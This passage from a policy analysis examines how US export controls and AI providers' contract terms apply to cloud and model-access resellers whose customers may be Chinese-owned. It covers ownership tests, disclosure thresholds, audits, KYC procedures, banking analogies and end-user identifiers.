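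Tan suggested that BIS concentrate its license reviews on clusters large enough to train models at the frontier. The rule's threshold is less than a fiftieth of the 48,000 chips in that example, so it will also affect companies that only adapt existing models or run them for users. The low threshold can be justified because a company can divide its work among several data centers and because running a model can be as useful to an army as training one. But it also means that many more providers have to investigate their resellers' customers.

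### Sales and bargaining power

American companies lose business because of restrictions. Tan reports that the largest US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where much of the demand comes from Chinese customers. Foreign data center operators that find American rules too burdensome might buy Chinese chips, and their countries might adopt Chinese technical standards too. Nvidia argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

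Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence, arguing that if Chinese developers can use American chips to match American models, they can take customers from American AI companies, which have also invested billions. Supporters can also point out that Chinese chip makers currently have few AI chips to spare for export, so a data center in Johor cannot easily switch. This is a good argument for the next few years, but it is weaker for a data center planning its purchases for the 2030s.

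*AI Export Controls*, from the US policy institute American Action Forum, says that the Act and a related bill would probably restrict adversaries' military and AI development but also limit innovation in the United States. How much of this harm would come from lost sales to China, and how much from checks on everyone else, depends on regulations that don't yet exist.

The two sides also disagree about leverage. Before November, opponents could argue that Washington should hold cloud controls in reserve, because it could use the threat only once. Imposing the controls might lead China to develop its own chips faster or to retaliate. In 2025, when the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, China restricted exports of rare earths. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs.

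Supporters of closing the rental route reply that American leverage is shrinking anyway, because Beijing is pressing its companies to use domestic chips. Closing the route would also make licenses to buy chips more valuable, because a Chinese company that can rent the best American chips in Malaysia has less reason to want permission to import weaker ones. That matters more now that the Bureau of Industry and Security considers some chip sales to China case by case.

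The November rule has made the argument for waiting largely obsolete. Washington can still bargain under case-by-case licensing, because it can approve rentals as well as refuse them. The Act would give it a further threat, because BIS could hold the new authority without using it.

### Insight into Chinese companies' work, and privacy

Chinese companies' use of American clouds may help US intelligence agencies learn what those companies can do. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If controls drive these companies to use Chinese chips in data centers in China, the agencies lose that source.

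Nobody has shown publicly how valuable it is, and Tan considers the question open. Chinese companies appear to prefer renting outside the United States, which already lowers its value, and resellers lower it further. A US provider that believes its customer is a Singapore reseller doesn't know that it holds a Chinese laboratory's data, and the government may not know to ask for it. If BIS required license applicants to name the end user and describe the work, licensing could recover some of what the agencies would lose.

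Other customers have a reason to object on privacy grounds. A control that depends on the purpose of customers' work pressures cloud companies to start monitoring that work, and every customer would face the same monitoring as the few who worry the government.

Supporters answer that a control can depend on the type of chip, the amount of computing and who owns the customer. The November rule mostly uses these criteria. A provider can add up chips and trace owners without opening any files, although it needs the names of its reseller's customers. The recommender exemption is different because a provider that relies on it needs evidence of what the chips are being used for. Getting that evidence from the customer claiming the exemption would be less intrusive than inspecting everyone's work.

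### Whether anyone can enforce the rule

Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that found BIS was short of staff for its work on hardware controls even before the rule. Restricted companies can also use shell companies to hide who owns them, spread their work over several data centers, and disguise the network address they connect from. Opponents conclude that the rule will impose costs on honest providers without stopping determined evaders.

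Supporters can reply that evasion becomes slower and more expensive when every large rental needs a plausible customer with a plausible owner. Providers also risk losing access to more chips, since they need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to get them. BIS also puts pressure on governments, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports.

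That pressure can also make investigations harder. Host countries would lose revenue, and many already resent American rules about buildings in their territory. A government that objects could, for example, refuse to help US officials find out who owns a local reseller.

The opponents' criticism is strongest where resellers are involved. If BIS had given itself more inspectors, they could have counted the 900 chips in the three-reseller example, but that would not have revealed the Chinese parent. The operator needs to get customers' names from the resellers, and BIS's summary of the rule includes no duty on resellers to provide them. For now, the operator's most direct way to get the names is to require disclosure in the contract.

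## Contract terms for resellers

A provider has the most power over a reseller before they sign a contract, because it can still refuse to supply the chips or the API key. It can ask for things that no law obliges the reseller to give, such as its customers' names. Published contracts show how much cloud companies and AI laboratories already ask for, and which terms a reseller could meet while still serving an excluded customer.

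### Permission to resell

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers build Claude into products for their own users but forbid them to resell the service without Anthropic's express approval. The operator of a relay therefore needs approval, but a company that builds Claude into a dictation program does not. Anthropic may not need to carry out a difficult investigation into where a relay's users are, because an unapproved relay is in breach even if all of them are in permitted countries.

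The ban is harder to apply to a product that does little more than pass requests on, such as a chat window with a new logo. Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a page for programmers, distinguishes an "application", a product with individual users, from a "passthrough", where a platform resells access to Claude to another company. But the platform chooses the label, and "application" is the default. An auditor can ask whether customers receive a key that works in their own programs. If they do, the platform is probably reselling access, whichever label it chose.

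OpenAI's warning about resale from unsupported countries makes a reseller's location matter as well as its permission.

Joining the partner network of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not by itself authorize a company to resell AWS services. AWS's terms for resellers that buy through a distributor allowed them to sell only approved services, and only as part of a package with something of their own (AWS, 2021).

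In October 2025 AWS added Bedrock, its service for using many companies' AI models, to its list of services approved for resale. Chen's *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic among the suppliers, but mentions resale limits only for Anthropic's models. Opti9, a reseller that passed Anthropic's separate approval process, calls it "rigorous", but Opti9 was advertising its own success and does not describe what Anthropic checked.

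Selling through a cloud platform also affects who can enforce the terms. On Bedrock, AWS runs the models, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the computers they run on, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic therefore depends largely on AWS for evidence about a reseller's customers. With Claude Platform on AWS, a different service, Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles logins and billing.

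Anthropic requires first-time Bedrock customers to submit a form describing what they want its models for. But AWS says that a customer can submit the form once for a whole organization, and that one of Bedrock's connection points does not require it. If a reseller owns the organization's main account, its single form could cover all its customers.

### Excluded end users and the 50% rule

Older contracts excluded users by location. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed customers and their users to use the service only in countries it supported, and it used the same sentence in an older version of its Bedrock terms. A Chinese company's subsidiary could comply by working from Singapore.

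Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) added a ban on organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The Decoder reports that the ban extends beyond Anthropic's direct customers.

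Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rule. Governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and those companies could use Claude to develop competing models. The rule therefore bars a company because of what its owners might do or be forced to do, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

A hypothetical software firm in Singapore illustrates how the percentage works. A Dutch holding company owns part of the firm, and a group from Hangzhou owns part of the holding company. All the other shareholders are from supported countries.

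| Hangzhou group's share of the holding company | Holding company's share of the firm | The two shares multiplied | Over the 50% line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 56% | Yes |
| 45% | 90% | 40.5% | No |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | Depends on how one counts |

If the Hangzhou group owns 80% of the holding company, which owns 70% of the firm, the group has a majority at both steps and owns 56% of the firm's value, so Anthropic's own rule prohibits it from serving the firm. If the shares are 45% and 90%, the group lacks a majority of the holding company and owns only 40.5% of the firm's value. The firm could still fall under the broader ban on control, for example if the group had the right to appoint most of the holding company's directors.

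If a group owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a firm, the group is entitled to only 36% of the firm's profits, but it can outvote the other owners of the holding company, which can outvote the other owners of the firm. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether to multiply the shares or trace voting control. Anthropic's stated concern is control, so the firm is probably barred. A resale contract should specify the method, or a reseller could multiply the shares and honestly certify a customer that the provider would reject.

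The contract should also cover companies that are exactly half Chinese-owned, which a test for more than 50% ownership would miss, and companies owned by Chinese individuals. If a Chinese citizen personally owns 60% of a firm, a test based on where the owner is headquartered would not cover it. For rented chips, the contract needs the ultimate-parent test from the November 2026 export rule. None of these definitions helps if a shareholder is secretly holding shares for someone else.

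### Separate and pooled accounts

The reseller can apply these exclusions without telling the provider whom it serves. To check that it has applied them, the provider needs to know who the customers are, and the most direct way to find out is to give each one a named account. The reseller pays the bill, but the provider sees each customer's usage separately. In a pooled arrangement, customers instead work inside the reseller's accounts.

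AWS has used both approaches:

| AWS arrangement | Whose account the customer uses | Who holds the master login | Who pays AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| End Customer Account Model | Its own, in its own name | The customer | The distributor |
| Distributor Account Model | The distributor's | The distributor, unless it hands it over after notifying AWS | The distributor |
| Billing Transfer, open to resellers since November 2025 | Its own, in its own organization | The customer | The reseller or distributor |

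In the first model, AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) requires the customer's full legal name and an email address at a domain the customer owns. According to the guide, some distributors may instead let customers use the distributors' own accounts.

Resellers can have honest reasons to hold their customers' master logins. In *AWS Account Resale Models*, the large software reseller SoftwareOne recommended the resale model in which it held every master login. It argued that it could protect the accounts better and restore access if a customer was locked out.

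AWS is now moving toward keeping each reseller's customers in separate organizations. AWS (2025) announced that resellers could use Billing Transfer, under which the reseller takes over a customer's bill while the customer keeps control of its own AWS organization. AWS's *Best practices* tells resellers that each such organization should serve only one customer to comply with their program terms, and explains how to split up an organization that holds several. SoftwareOne's *FAQs* report that AWS is phasing out both older models but has not yet extended Billing Transfer to second-tier resale. If so, the change does not yet cover some of the longer resale chains, where the provider knows least about the customers.

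The same questions apply to other cloud companies' partner programs, such as Microsoft's or Google's: whose legal name is on the account, who holds the master login, and who accepted the provider's terms of use.

In the earlier example of the reseller with 800 busy chips, separate accounts would have shown the provider that 605 of them were in one account under one name. But the name could still belong to a front company or to another reseller. The provider also can't check the customer's name against a bank account, because the billing and tax details on the account are the distributor's.

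### Disclosure of customers above a set size

If a reseller pools its customers, the contract can require it to report who they are. Resellers fear losing customers to the provider, so they object that their customer list is a trade secret.

AWS's own terms show that the objection can be overcome. In 2021 AWS required distributors to report each month the reseller's name and the customer's company name, email domain, city, country and postal code for every account, including accounts in the distributor's name. Companies had to accept this to sell AWS, although a smaller provider might not have the bargaining power to insist on it. AWS did not require distributors to report who owned the customer, so a Hangzhou group's subsidiary in Singapore could have appeared simply as a Singapore company.

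A provider can partly meet the objection by asking only for the names of large customers. Suppose the contract requires the reseller to name any customer with more than 40 of the 800 chips. If 40 customers have 20 chips each, the reseller names nobody. If 39 customers have five chips each and one has 605, it names only the customer with 605.

A customer could stay below such a threshold by splitting its chips among several companies. To split 605 chips with no more than 40 in each company, it would need at least 16 companies. The contract should therefore count all companies with the same ultimate parent as one customer, although this helps only if the reseller finds out who the parent is.

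The threshold must also be far lower than 759 H100s, the number that exceeds the limit in export law. In the earlier example, three resellers each supplied 300 chips to the same Chinese group. A contract threshold of 759 would reveal none of the customers, while a threshold of 40 would reveal them all.

Even a threshold of 40 chips is too high for customers that the export rule restricts. Nineteen unrelated Chinese customers with 40 chips each would have 760 in total, and the reseller would not have to name any of them. On the cautious reading of the rule, which adds all restricted customers together, that total requires a license. The contract therefore needs a separate clause that makes the reseller name every restricted customer, however few chips it has.

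The reseller could also give the complete list to an independent examiner, such as an accounting firm, which would tell the provider only about customers that are excluded or above the threshold. Resellers worried about losing customers would find this more reassuring than a promise from the provider's own staff. However, if each reseller hires its own examiner, nobody can add up the three groups of 300 chips. One examiner should check all of a provider's resellers, and the provider should choose it, because an examiner that depends on the reseller for work has a reason to be lenient.

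### Flow-down clauses

A flow-down clause requires the reseller to put certain terms into its contracts with its customers, and requires those customers to do the same with theirs. Without one, a reseller could truthfully say that its customer never agreed to the exclusions.

One set of AWS license terms for its resellers' customers makes each customer responsible for its own end users. The customer must ensure that its agreements with those users are consistent with AWS's terms, and must cut off a user immediately if it learns of a violation.

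The words "become aware" weaken the clause, because a customer that never asks its users any questions is unlikely to become aware of anything. A better clause would also apply when the customer should have known, and would require it to check who its users are.

A flow-down clause also gets weaker with each additional reseller, because each company depends on the next to pass the terms on. In its 2021 terms, AWS limited this problem for distributors' accounts by forbidding customers to sell or transfer their login details, except to agents and subcontractors working for them. Adding another reseller to the chain is then itself a breach.

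A provider can enforce its contract with a reseller without having a contract with the end user, and it can require the reseller to let it enforce key terms against the end user directly. This answers another objection resellers can raise, that the provider has no right to demand anything from an end user it has no contract with.

The provider can also sign a contract with the end user even when a reseller handles the sale. When a US government body orders through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the agreement one between Anthropic and that body. AWS similarly contracts with customers who have their own accounts. In one form of its reseller agreement, AWS (2018) reserved the right to contact those customers directly and to end their access. Resellers worried about losing customers would dislike the right to direct contact, but it lets a provider confirm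 that a customer exists.

### Records and audits

An auditor can examine only the records the reseller has kept. For rented compute, the contract should require the reseller to keep an assignment log, along with its customers' contracts, invoices and ownership documents. For model access, it should require a log that matches each request to a customer. It is reasonable to require the reseller to keep these records for two years after a customer leaves, which is the period the US government once proposed for identity records. The provider has to keep its own usage records for the same period, or it will have nothing to compare the reseller's log with.

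A reseller can falsify a log, but would struggle to keep it consistent with its own invoices and the provider's totals for two years.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig recommends that data center operators' contracts include audit rights, regular written confirmation from customers that they are not using the chips for prohibited purposes, and a right to terminate if a customer breaks its commitments (*Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*). Written confirmation proves little by itself, since a dishonest customer will sign it, but it makes a customer's later claim to have misunderstood the rules less believable.

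Anthropic's standard terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, "including to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". A reseller might argue that this covers its own identity but not its customers'. It might also point out that the requirement supports compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from its regional policy. Anthropic could reply that it cannot verify how a reseller uses the service without knowing who the reseller's customers are, but a contract written for resellers should be clear enough to prevent this dispute.

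A more practical objection to audit rights is that providers rarely use them, because audits are expensive and annoy good customers. Dishonest resellers will not worry about a right that nobody uses, so the contract can set a schedule for audits.

Suppose an examiner checks four of the 40 customers at random each year. Each customer has a 10% chance of being checked in any year and about a 27% chance over three years (1 − 0.9³). An examiner who also checked the largest customer would find the one with 605 chips in the first year. The random checks are still useful because an excluded customer may be small.

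Comparing the assignment log with the provider's own total is much cheaper than a full audit, and software could do it every month. The provider can then reserve full audits for cases where the figures do not match.

### Notice of changes in ownership or use

Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers from transferring their contracts without permission. This rule would not normally cover a takeover, because if a Chinese group buys the shares of a reseller's customer, the customer is still the same company with the same contract. The reseller needs its customers to promise separately that they will report a new owner.

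A change in use can also trigger the November rule's license requirement, so a reseller should give notice before it reassigns a large block of chips. A reseller usually can't give advance notice of a takeover, because buyers keep such deals secret until they announce them, so a deadline of a few days afterward is realistic.

This clause fails easily because the reseller can report only what its customers tell it, and a customer that is a subsidiary may not learn quickly that a company several levels above it has been sold. Confirming ownership every year catches some of the changes that the notices miss. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) similarly advises operators to check customers' identity and use throughout the relationship.

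### Suspension

Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. It does not have to prove the breach first, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

Anthropic must ordinarily give 30 days' notice to terminate the contract for a serious breach, and the customer can prevent this by correcting the problem in that time. If a chip rental contract offered only that remedy, the customer with 605 chips could use them for another 30 days, or 435,600 chip-hours, before the provider cut it off.

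If 40 customers share one pooled account, the provider will hesitate to suspend it over one suspected customer because that would also stop the other 39 customers' work. The contract should let the provider order the reseller to disconnect a single customer within hours. It should allow the provider to suspend the whole account only if the reseller refuses or cannot identify the customer. This gives the reseller a good reason to keep an accurate assignment log.

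### Liability

Liability clauses determine who pays when a reseller has served someone it should not have. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against other people's claims that arise from what users sent to the model or from users' breaches of certain rules. These rules include the usage policy and the ban on training competing models, but not the regional policy. This duty has no cap. For most other losses, the customer owes at most what it paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits.

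If a chip rental contract had the same cap, the provider might not be able to recover the full amount of a fine from the reseller. Greenberg Traurig puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a reseller had paid $6 million over the year and the authorities treated all of it as one transaction, the provider could face a penalty of $12 million and recover at most $6 million.

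Raising the cap helps only if the reseller has money. A company with four employees and rented offices may have less than it owes, so the provider can ask the reseller for a deposit or its parent company for a guarantee. The contract also cannot transfer the provider's own legal duties to the reseller. Greenberg Traurig warns that an intermediary's failure to obtain required information typically will not protect the operator, particularly if the operator ignored warning signs.

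### Model terms for a reseller with 40 customers

These terms are for a reseller that rents 800 H100 chips from one provider and pools its 40 customers in one account. They state the disclosure threshold in total processing performance (TPP), so it still works if the reseller switches to newer chips.

1. **Resale.** The reseller may sell the computing to its own customers. They may not sell it on without the provider's written consent.
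2. **Excluded customers.** The reseller needs the provider's written consent to supply any company, of any size, that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. The same applies if owners from listed countries, including individuals, together hold 50% or more of the company. If such owners hold at least half of a shareholder, that shareholder's whole stake counts.
3. **Assignment.** The reseller gives each customer a permanent code and assigns each chip to only one customer at a time.
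4. **Disclosure.** Each month the reseller sends an independent examiner a list of its customers, their ultimate parents and the most chips each had at once. The provider chooses the examiner and uses the same one for all its resellers. The examiner tells the provider's compliance staff about any excluded customer, and any customer with more than 640,000 TPP at once (about 40 H100s). It adds together companies with the same ultimate parent, including those that buy through different resellers. The compliance staff may not share the names with the sales staff.
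5. **Flow-down.** The reseller puts terms 1, 2 and 8 into every customer's contract and gives the provider the right to enforce them.
6. **Records.** The reseller keeps its assignment log, contracts, invoices and ownership documents until two years after a customer leaves.
7. **Audits.** Each month the examiner compares the assignment log with the provider's usage records. Each year it checks the largest customer and four others that it picks at random. The provider may order another check if it gives the examiner a specific reason.
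8. **Changes.** Customers tell the reseller about a new owner within five working days of learning of it, and the reseller tells the examiner the next day. The reseller gives the examiner ten days' notice before it assigns more than 40 chips to a different customer or purpose. Every customer confirms its ownership once a year.
9. **Suspension.** If the provider reasonably suspects a breach of term 2, the reseller disconnects the customer within four hours. The provider may suspend the whole account if the reseller does not do so, or cannot tell which chips the customer is using.
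10. **Liability.** The reseller pays the provider's investigation costs and, where the law allows, any fines that result from its breach of these terms, up to three times the past year's fees. There is no limit if it knowingly gave false information. It leaves a deposit equal to three months' fees.

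## Verifying the reseller's customers and passing their identity to the provider

A reseller that agrees to name its customers may still give a false name, or a real one the provider doesn't recognize. Someone has to confirm that the company exists, find out who owns it, and link it to the chips or requests it uses. Banks take the first two steps under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Providers of AI computing increasingly do the same for their direct customers, but they have no standard procedure for a reseller's customers.

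### The scheme Egan and Heim proposed

President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021 to counter hackers. Microsoft later called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI, and in 2023 Egan and Heim worked out how providers could apply such checks to AI computing.

Their scheme would cover only customers whose total computing passed a threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, so that few customers would need a check. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the check.

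The provider would collect these records:

| Subject | Records |
|---|---|
| The company | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number, articles of association, directors, senior managers and board members |
| Key staff and owners | Full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, number of a government identity document |
| The work | General purpose of the computing |

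In this scheme, an owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against domestic and foreign government registers. Egan and Heim expected customers to have most of the documents ready, because banks already ask for them.

After the first check, the provider would watch for changes, such as a customer that had planned only to run a finished model but now seemed to be training a model. It would report high-risk customers to the government, including companies on US blacklists, companies whose owners or directors have strong ties to a country of concern, and companies with unclear funding. Megaspeed would have been in the last group in 2024, because its accounts did not show who had paid for most of its assets.

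Egan and Heim mention resellers only once in the scheme. They say the provider would investigate sublessors, meaning companies that rent out computing they have rented, "where relevant". They do not explain when this is relevant, or whether the provider should also check the sublessor's customers.

The October 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would also have missed most of those customers, since a customer with 605 H100 chips would need about 13 years to reach it. Egan and Heim wanted to find the developers of the most powerful models, but the export rule of November 2026 can apply to a customer with 759 H100s from the first day.

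### The US proposal of January 2024

The October 2023 order also required the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers, as Heim and Egan noted in supporting it. Commerce's proposed rule, published on January 29, 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report on those that trained large AI models (Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The identity checks would also have covered beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer (Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*).

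Each company would have run a "customer identification program", a written procedure for these checks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, the American provider would separately have had to ensure that its foreign resellers maintained one too. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the provider would have been responsible for the resellers' compliance. A Singapore reseller would have checked its own customers, so this arrangement would not by itself have given the American provider their names.

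Commerce could have exempted some companies, and banned or set conditions on customers from particular countries. According to Mondaq, providers and resellers would have had a year to set up their programs, which would have covered existing and new customers.

*Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (Inside Cybersecurity, 2024) reported that the trade association BSA asked for changes to the requirements. BSA argued that providers cannot see inside a reseller's business, which is a strong objection to holding a provider responsible for checks it never witnesses. A provider can read the reseller's written procedure, but it needs to sample customer files to learn whether the reseller follows it. A right to audit the reseller would largely solve this problem, at some cost.

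The proposal also required verification only of foreign customers, a gap that mattered more for concealment because a foreign company could have bought computing through a company registered in the United States. Heim and colleagues recommended that providers also record and validate domestic customers that use about as much computing as the leading models do.

As far as public records show, the rule never took effect. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as proposed but not enacted. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no final rule for the Federal Register entry.

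Part of its legal basis is also gone. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order that contained the instructions on AI training reports and foreign resellers, according to a March 2026 presidential notice published by GovInfo. The January 2021 order on identity checks still stands, so Commerce could probably revive the checks on direct customers more easily than the reseller duties.

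For now, a provider has to design the procedure itself. The November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence" but does not list the documents needed, and the only other requirements are those in the provider's own contracts.

### Which customers to check, and how thoroughly

Egan and Heim suggested combining a light check of all cloud customers with a full investigation of the largest. The same idea suits a reseller. The levels below are a suggestion for the reseller with 800 H100s and 40 customers, and use the threshold of 40 chips from the model contract terms:

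| Customer | What to confirm | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer | Registration number and address, ultimate parent, no match on US blacklists, payment from an account in the company's own name | Once a year, and after any change of owner |
| More than 40 chips at once | Also every company and person in the ownership chain, the directors, the source of the money, the purpose of the work, and whether the customer resells | Every six months, and before a large increase |
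| Any customer with a restricted ultimate parent | Also whether the supplier has an export license or needs one | Every month, with all such customers' chips added together |

The light check has to cover every customer because a small customer can be one of several with the same parent company. It can still be quick. For a Portuguese software firm owned entirely by its two founders, it might take one extract from the company register and one search of the blacklists.

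Providers can adapt the 50% and 80% warnings to the export limit of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). With H100s, the first warning would come at about 380 chips and the second at about 607, counting all restricted customers together. In the example of three resellers that each supply 300 chips to one Chinese group, the data center operator would reach the first warning after identifying the second subsidiary, and could then look for the third before breaking the rule.

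The safest rule is to give a customer no chips until its check is complete, because a provider can't take back computing that the customer has already used. A reseller may lose impatient customers this way, so the provider should set the same rule for all its resellers.

### Following the ownership chain

Take the subsidiary in Tokyo from the three-reseller example, and suppose that a Singapore holding company stands between it and the Chinese group. A checker could trace its owners in this order:

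1. Get an extract directly from the Japanese company register, because a copy supplied by the customer could be forged. The extract confirms that the company exists and names its directors, but not its shareholders.
2. Ask the company for its list of shareholders, certified by an outside lawyer or accountant. The list names the Singapore holding company.
3. Buy the holding company's record from the Singapore register, which does list shareholders. It names a company in Hangzhou.
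4. Repeat the search in China until no company higher up holds control. That company is the ultimate parent.

The checker should record the percentage, the date and the document for each step, so that a later examiner can repeat the search and see what has changed.

The ownership search must record companies as well as people. If it covers only individuals who own 25% or more, it may correctly find no one, because a large listed company may have thousands of shareholders and none with a stake that big. Yet whether the export rule applies depends on where that company is headquartered.

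The 25% threshold is still useful because it identifies owners that a majority test would miss. In one earlier contract example, a Hangzhou group held 36% of a Singapore firm through a holding company. A checker who recorded only owners of more than half the firm's value would leave the group out, but a form with a 25% threshold would include it, provided the form covered companies.

For Anthropic's models, the checker needs individual owners' home addresses as well as their nationalities. Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's policy has excluded businesses controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations in an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called the update a clarification, though its 2025 announcement had left unclear whether the rule covered majority owners who were individuals.

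The US register of beneficial owners will not help a checker find out who owns a US company, because the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from it in March 2025. Egan and Heim had hoped the new register would make shell companies less of a problem. A checker who finds a Delaware company in the chain has to rely on documents from the company itself or refuse the customer.

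Ownership records also leave out people who use the computing but own no part of the customer. INF Tech's records would have led a checker to its shareholders, but not to Fudan University, whose representatives reportedly took part in INF Tech's negotiations for chips in Jakarta. The checker should therefore ask who will log in, and compare those names with the people who negotiated the contract and the holder of the account that pays for it.

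The reseller is best placed to collect the documents, since it already deals with the customer. But it is a poor choice to approve the customer, because it loses a sale whenever a customer fails the check. The provider has more reason to worry about breaking the export rule, but it might try to win the customer for itself. An outside examiner can avoid both problems if the provider appoints it and it contacts the customers directly. An examiner that only reads files from the reseller can't detect an invented customer.

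### How banks deal with another bank's customers

Banks have long faced a similar problem. A small bank in Kenya that wants to send dollars usually opens an account at a large bank in New York, called its correspondent bank. Payments for all the Kenyan bank's customers pass through that account, much as a reseller's customers all use the reseller's account at the provider.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires the correspondent to investigate the Kenyan bank. The correspondent must understand the bank's business, its reputation and how well the authorities supervise it, and must assess the bank's controls against money laundering. A senior manager at the correspondent must approve the relationship.

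The correspondent generally doesn't have to check the Kenyan bank's customers. The FATF said in its 2016 guidance that its standards don't require this "know your customer's customer" check. It wanted to stop large banks, worried about cost and risk, from closing the accounts of smaller banks in poor countries. Instead, the correspondent monitors the payments and asks the Kenyan bank about any that look unusual.

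The rule is stricter for "payable-through" accounts, which the Kenyan bank's customers can use directly. The correspondent must satisfy itself that the Kenyan bank has checked those customers and can hand over the records on request. In most cross-border transfers, the sending bank must also pass on the names of the payer and the recipient, so the correspondent sees the names but relies on another bank to have verified them.

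A reseller would have a weak argument if it cited the 2016 guidance to claim that providers, like banks, need not know their customers' customers. The Kenyan bank needs a license, and a regulator enforces its legal duty to check its own customers. A chip reseller usually has no such supervisor. The US export rule also goes further than the banking guidance, because a data center operator may need a license for an end user that it supplies indirectly. Customers who log in directly to the provider's machines resemble payable-through customers, so the stricter rule for payable-through accounts is the better comparison.

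The FATF's worry about small banks does apply to resellers. If each new customer requires several days of legal work from the provider, the provider may simply drop its smallest resellers, including honest ones. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost far less because it would apply to so few customers, but checks that start at 40 chips would apply to many more.

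Banking also shows that rules achieve little without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported.

### Four ways to connect a customer with its use

A customer's file is of little use if nobody can tell which chips or requests belong to that customer. A provider can use four methods to make the connection, and each of them depends on the reseller's honesty to a different degree:

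| Method | What the provider learns from an honest reseller | What the provider still knows if the reseller lies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for each customer | Each customer's use, from the provider's own records | How much each account used, but not whose account it is or whether one customer has several |
| An end-user identifier with each request | Which requests come from the same customer | Nothing reliable, because the reseller chooses the codes |
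| A customer's digital signature | That the customer approved the request or the use | That someone with the customer's key approved it, if the reseller does not hold the key |
| A third party that holds the names | That each code belongs to a checked company | Which companies the third party checked, but not which of them really used the service |

Separate accounts give the strongest evidence of how much each customer uses, because the reseller can't alter the provider's meter. They are harder to arrange for model access, where one program may serve thousands of people, and laboratories mostly use end-user identifiers instead.

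### End-user identifiers in current use

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for programmers, recommends that every request include a stable code for the user, such as "user_123456", in a field called the safety identifier. OpenAI advises customers to make the code by hashing the user's email address or account number. A hash function always turns the same address into the same string of characters, which nobody can turn back into the address.

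OpenAI sorts requests to its models by risk. If a company repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and, usually after seven days, cuts the whole company off from the model. If the requests include codes that identify individual users, OpenAI can block only the user responsible. This gives an honest reseller a good reason to send the codes, because its other customers are then less likely to lose access over one dangerous user.

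However, the codes are optional, and OpenAI currently describes these blocks as a response to suspicious biology or chemistry requests, without mentioning users from excluded countries. OpenAI also relies on the reseller to stop a blocked user from opening a new account, which would come with a new code.

OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* lets a service send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. The ID links the requests from one visit, but the same person gets a new ID on the next visit. The safety identifier replaced an older field called "user", so an auditor may find the codes under that name in a reseller's old records.

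Anthropic has a similar field called "user_id". LangChain4j is a programming tool that connects to Claude, and its page *Class AnthropicMetadata* says the field helps detect abuse and tells programmers not to include names, email addresses or phone numbers. Both companies therefore ask for a code that tells users apart without naming them.

Customers can also send a code through an intermediary. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* explains how customers of Vercel's gateway can attach one to requests for OpenAI's models. OpenRouter accepts a code for each end user and mixes it into a new hashed identity, which it sends to laboratories that require one. It never forwards the original code (OpenRouter's *User Tracking*).

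To find the person behind one of these hashed identities, a laboratory has to ask OpenRouter which customer sent the request, and that customer then has to look up the user in its own records. This fails if either company has deleted its records. If the customer sends no codes, its users share a single identity, and a block caused by one of them can affect the whole account.

OpenRouter also lets companies register their users' codes in advance. An auditor should not count this as a KYC check, because registering a code does not create a login for the user, and deactivating the code does not stop the user's requests.

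A dishonest reseller can make these codes worthless. It could spread 150,000 requests from one laboratory over 1,000 codes, so that only 150 appear under each. It could also give all its customers the same code. The provider could not detect either trick from the field alone.

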